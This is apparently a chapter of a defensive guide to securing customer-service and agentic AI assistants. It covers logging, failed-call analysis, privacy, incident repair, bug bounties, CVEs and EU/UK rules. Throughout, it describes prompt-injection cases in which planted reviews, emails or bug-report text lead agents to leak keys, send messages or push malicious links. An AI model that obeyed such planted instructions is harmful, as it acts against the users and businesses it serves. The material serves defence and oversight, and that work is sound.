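Companies often leave out the second item. *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that tests what users type and scans what its support bot writes. An attacker adds a document to the bot's knowledge base, the retrieval system selects it, and the model follows the instructions in it. The user's message was harmless, so a log of messages and replies would show a strange answer but not its cause.

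The values in each tool call matter as much as the tool's name. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the agent called only the tool the user expected, and the changed recipient was the sign of an attack.

### Why failed calls deserve attention

A failed call can be a near miss, in which an attacker misled the model but ordinary code blocked the action. Suppose a dishonest customer gets the assistant to request a £400 refund on a £40 kettle, and the refund function rejects it. The customer changes the story, and the assistant next requests a refund on somebody else's order. The system logs each rejection, while the customer uses the assistant's replies to refine the next attempt.

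Suppose one message in 500 from honest customers leads to a rejected call. If rejections are independent, an honest customer who sends 20 messages has about a one in 110,000 chance of causing three or more rejections. An alarm set at three would almost never go off by mistake. In practice, honest customers' rejections cluster too. A customer with the wrong order number may try it repeatedly, and a fault in the connector can make everybody's lookups fail at once. An employee should therefore look at the reasons for the rejections before blocking an account.

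The shop should also group failed calls by the items in the context, which it can do only if the log records sources. Counting by customer won't reveal the stranger who posted a review, because each failure occurs in a different customer's conversation. If ten unrelated customers' conversations each contain a refused email to an outside address, and the same review was in the context every time, the review is the most likely cause.

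Failed calls do not reveal every attack. An instruction that the model ignores may cause no call, and one that works the first time causes a successful call. The shop should also look for unusual successful calls, such as a refund that nobody in the conversation asked for.

### Logs and privacy

A complete log contains customers' addresses, complaints and anything else they typed. Check Point Research reports that the share of prompts to AI tools with a high risk of exposing sensitive data rose from 2 to 4 per cent in a year. Those prompts came from employees of Check Point's customers, but the figure gives an idea of what a company collects when it saves every prompt.

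Stored records can leak without an attack. Claude Code saves the commands that a developer approves in a local settings file, and some of those commands contain passwords or keys. Check Point scanned about 46,500 published code packages and found that 428 included this file by accident. About one in 13 of those, or roughly 33 packages, contained working credentials.

Data protection law in the EU and UK requires companies to keep only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But investigating an attack can require older records. A planted instruction can stay in the assistant's notes for weeks before it does anything, and if the shop has deleted the original conversation by then, nobody can find out where the note came from. Automatically removing names and addresses reduces the personal data kept, but it can also remove the value that shows where stolen data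 was going.

A workable compromise is to keep two logs. One holds the full text for perhaps 30 days, and only a few employees can read it. The other holds times, tool names, reasons for rejection and the identifiers of reviews and emails, and the shop can keep it for a year because it reveals much less. When somebody reports an attack, an employee can save the relevant full text before it is deleted. The harness should never write passwords or access tokens to either log.

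The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an unsolved problem, particularly for long tasks that involve several agents. Monitoring also carries a security risk. Logs contain attackers' text, so an AI tool that reads them to look for attacks can end up following instructions planted in them. Such a tool should not be able to change anything.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose a customer reports that the assistant recommended a stranger's payment page. An employee finds the conversation in the log and sees that the context included a review with a planted instruction. The employee also finds that the review entered 400 other conversations and that 12 replies contained the link. The shop can now warn those 12 customers without alarming everyone else.

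The employee next has to decide how serious the weakness is. The usual scale for software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data could leak, but the system has no separate entry for how often an attack works. The worst action the instruction could have caused is a better starting point for the shop than the harm that occurred. If the same review could have triggered emails or refunds, the problem is urgent even though only 12 customers saw a link.

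Temporary limits take minutes, so the shop should apply them before making a proper repair. It can delete the review, stop the assistant from reading any reviews and block outside links in its replies. It should also erase notes that the assistant saved in the affected conversations. If the shop can't tell how far the attack reached, it can switch off refunds and emails and bring back the old web form. If personal data has leaked, a company generally has 72 hours from discovery to notify the regulator under EU and UK law, unless the leak is unlikely to put anybody at risk.

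The permanent repair should be in ordinary code where possible, such as a rule that replies may link only to the shop's own pages. Software repairs can also be fast. In 2025, the security company Aikido showed that text in a public bug report could make an AI agent leak access keys from one of Google's code projects. Google patched the flaw within four days, according to SmarterArticles.

The shop can't repair the rented model. It can send the saved context to the AI company, which may use it in later training, and it can keep a copy as a permanent test. A new model version may bring the weakness back, so the shop should repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt or a tool changes, running it enough times to catch an attack that works only occasionally. Bahmad recommends running such tests before the new version goes live, in addition to the checks on live traffic.

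### OpenAI's repair cycle for ChatGPT Atlas

An AI company can change both the model and the software around it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user.

In December 2025, OpenAI discovered a new class of attack using its automated attacker, a model it trained to find prompt injections. In OpenAI's example, a user with a malicious email in their inbox asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

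OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks that still worked and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to look for weaknesses outside the model, including in its monitoring and the safety instructions it adds to the context. The company plans to do the same with attacks it sees in live use.

OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's private reasoning and practise on a simulation, an advantage no outsider can match. The process is sensible, but OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update or say how long the repair took, so the case doesn't show how much safer the browser became. OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions.

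OpenAI has since extended its defenses beyond Atlas. It uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its general models and limits outgoing data in Lockdown Mode. The data limits matter because there is always some time between discovering an attack and patching the vulnerability.

Google similarly treats indirect prompt injection in its office products as an ongoing technical problem, not one you "solve" and move on from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

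### Bug bounties and vulnerability numbers

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Google includes AI products in one of its programmes. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the outside tests that the AI company Reflection arranged before releasing its model Beam included a public bounty for indirect prompt injection, run by Gray Swan. Holding the bounty before release makes sense because Reflection can't recall an open-weight model afterwards.

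The hard part is deciding what to pay for, because anyone can get a chatbot to write something odd and most reports of this are worthless. The shop could pay only for reports that show a concrete effect, such as a refund that breaks its refund policy or the disclosure of another customer's address. It could give researchers test accounts with invented orders, ask for the time of each attempt so that it can find the log entry, and repeat the attack to measure how often it works. It should also promise not to threaten researchers who follow the rules, to avoid a dispute like the one over Eurostar's chatbot.

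A CVE number gives everyone a common name for a flaw once it has been found. The system suits flaws that belong to a particular product and are fixed in a later version. Check Point, for example, found that a setting hidden in a project's files could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project. Anthropic patched the flaw, which is recorded as CVE-2025-59536.

It is much harder to assign an identifying number to a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. If retraining lowers an attack's success rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it's unclear whether the flaw is fixed, and the next update may change the rate again. Two researchers who use differently worded attacks may have found one weakness or two. Similar attacks also work on other companies' models, so a number assigned to one product would cover only part of the problem.

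EchoLeak received a CVE number even though the attack began with a planted instruction. It was a complete route for stealing data through a single product, and Microsoft could close it. This suggests assigning CVE numbers to the route and the software that allowed it, and describing the model's behaviour separately, with its success rate and the version tested. For the general technique, Bahmad points to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems with an entry for indirect prompt injection.

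Companies can also disagree about whether a flaw exists. In April 2026, the security company OX Security announced what it considered a basic flaw in the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic, which created the protocol, replied that the behaviour was intentional, SmarterArticles reports. A supplier that takes this position won't release a patch, so companies that use the product have to add their own protection.

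### Who is responsible for what

The Frontier Model Forum assigns security work according to what each party controls. Model developers should keep improving resistance to prompt injection and poisoned memory. The company that deploys a feature should restrict its access, isolate it, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs. Toolmakers are responsible for what their tools do, and users are responsible for the permissions they grant. AI developers fund the Forum, so they have an interest in how it divides the work, but the principle of matching responsibility to control is sound.

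For the kettle shop, the division looks like this:

| Problem | Who can repair it | What the shop can do at once |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows an instruction in a review | The AI company | Remove reviews from the context |
| A new model version fails an old test | The AI company | Return to the previous version, if it is still available |
| The connector sends a changed tool description | The outside firm | Stop using the connector |
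| The refund function accepts £400 for a £40 kettle | The shop | Switch off automatic refunds |
| An employee can't see what a refund request is for | The shop | Hold large refunds until the next morning |

The shop can limit the damage from every problem in the table but can repair only the last two. Its contracts should therefore require the AI company and the outside firm to notify it of changes, name an emergency contact and share relevant logs after an attack.

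Customers are in a weaker position because they can't inspect any of this. The shop chose the model and the connector, and it dealt with the customers. Air Canada's failed attempt to disown its chatbot's answer suggests that a court won't readily let the shop blame a supplier, although the shop may be able to recover its losses from that supplier later.

### Standards and law

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published the technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and it is now the basis of a European Standard, EN 304 223. Compliance is voluntary. The specification distinguishes developers, who build a model or system, from system operators, who run one. Under the specification, operators have to log system and user actions, and both groups have to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Developers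 should treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. The kettle shop is an operator, and it is probably also a developer because it wrote its own harness.

OWASP's lists are also voluntary. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. A newer list covers agents, and SmarterArticles reports that prompt injection is relevant to six of its ten categories. The lists help companies find gaps in a design, but a company can't easily test itself against a list of dangers. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is more useful for testing because it sets out requirements to check, with chapters on user input, the model's output, memory and agents' actions.

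The EU AI Act is binding, but Article 15 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These must be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. In Bahmad's summary, they must withstand adversarial inputs, poisoned data and models, and attacks on confidentiality. A planted instruction fits the description of an input designed to cause a model to make mistakes, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. The system's provider must meet these requirements. Under another article, the company that uses the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

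A shop's customer-service assistant is probably not high-risk, but a tool that screens job applicants is. The hidden CV text that David C describes would therefore be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states provisionally agreed that the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. A company with a high-risk system should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date.

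Government guidance on agents is newer and more specific, but it isn't law. The 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies fits the kettle shop's situation most closely. Its example of the compromised scheduling component gives the shop good reason to review its connector's access every few months and whenever the connector gains a new tool.
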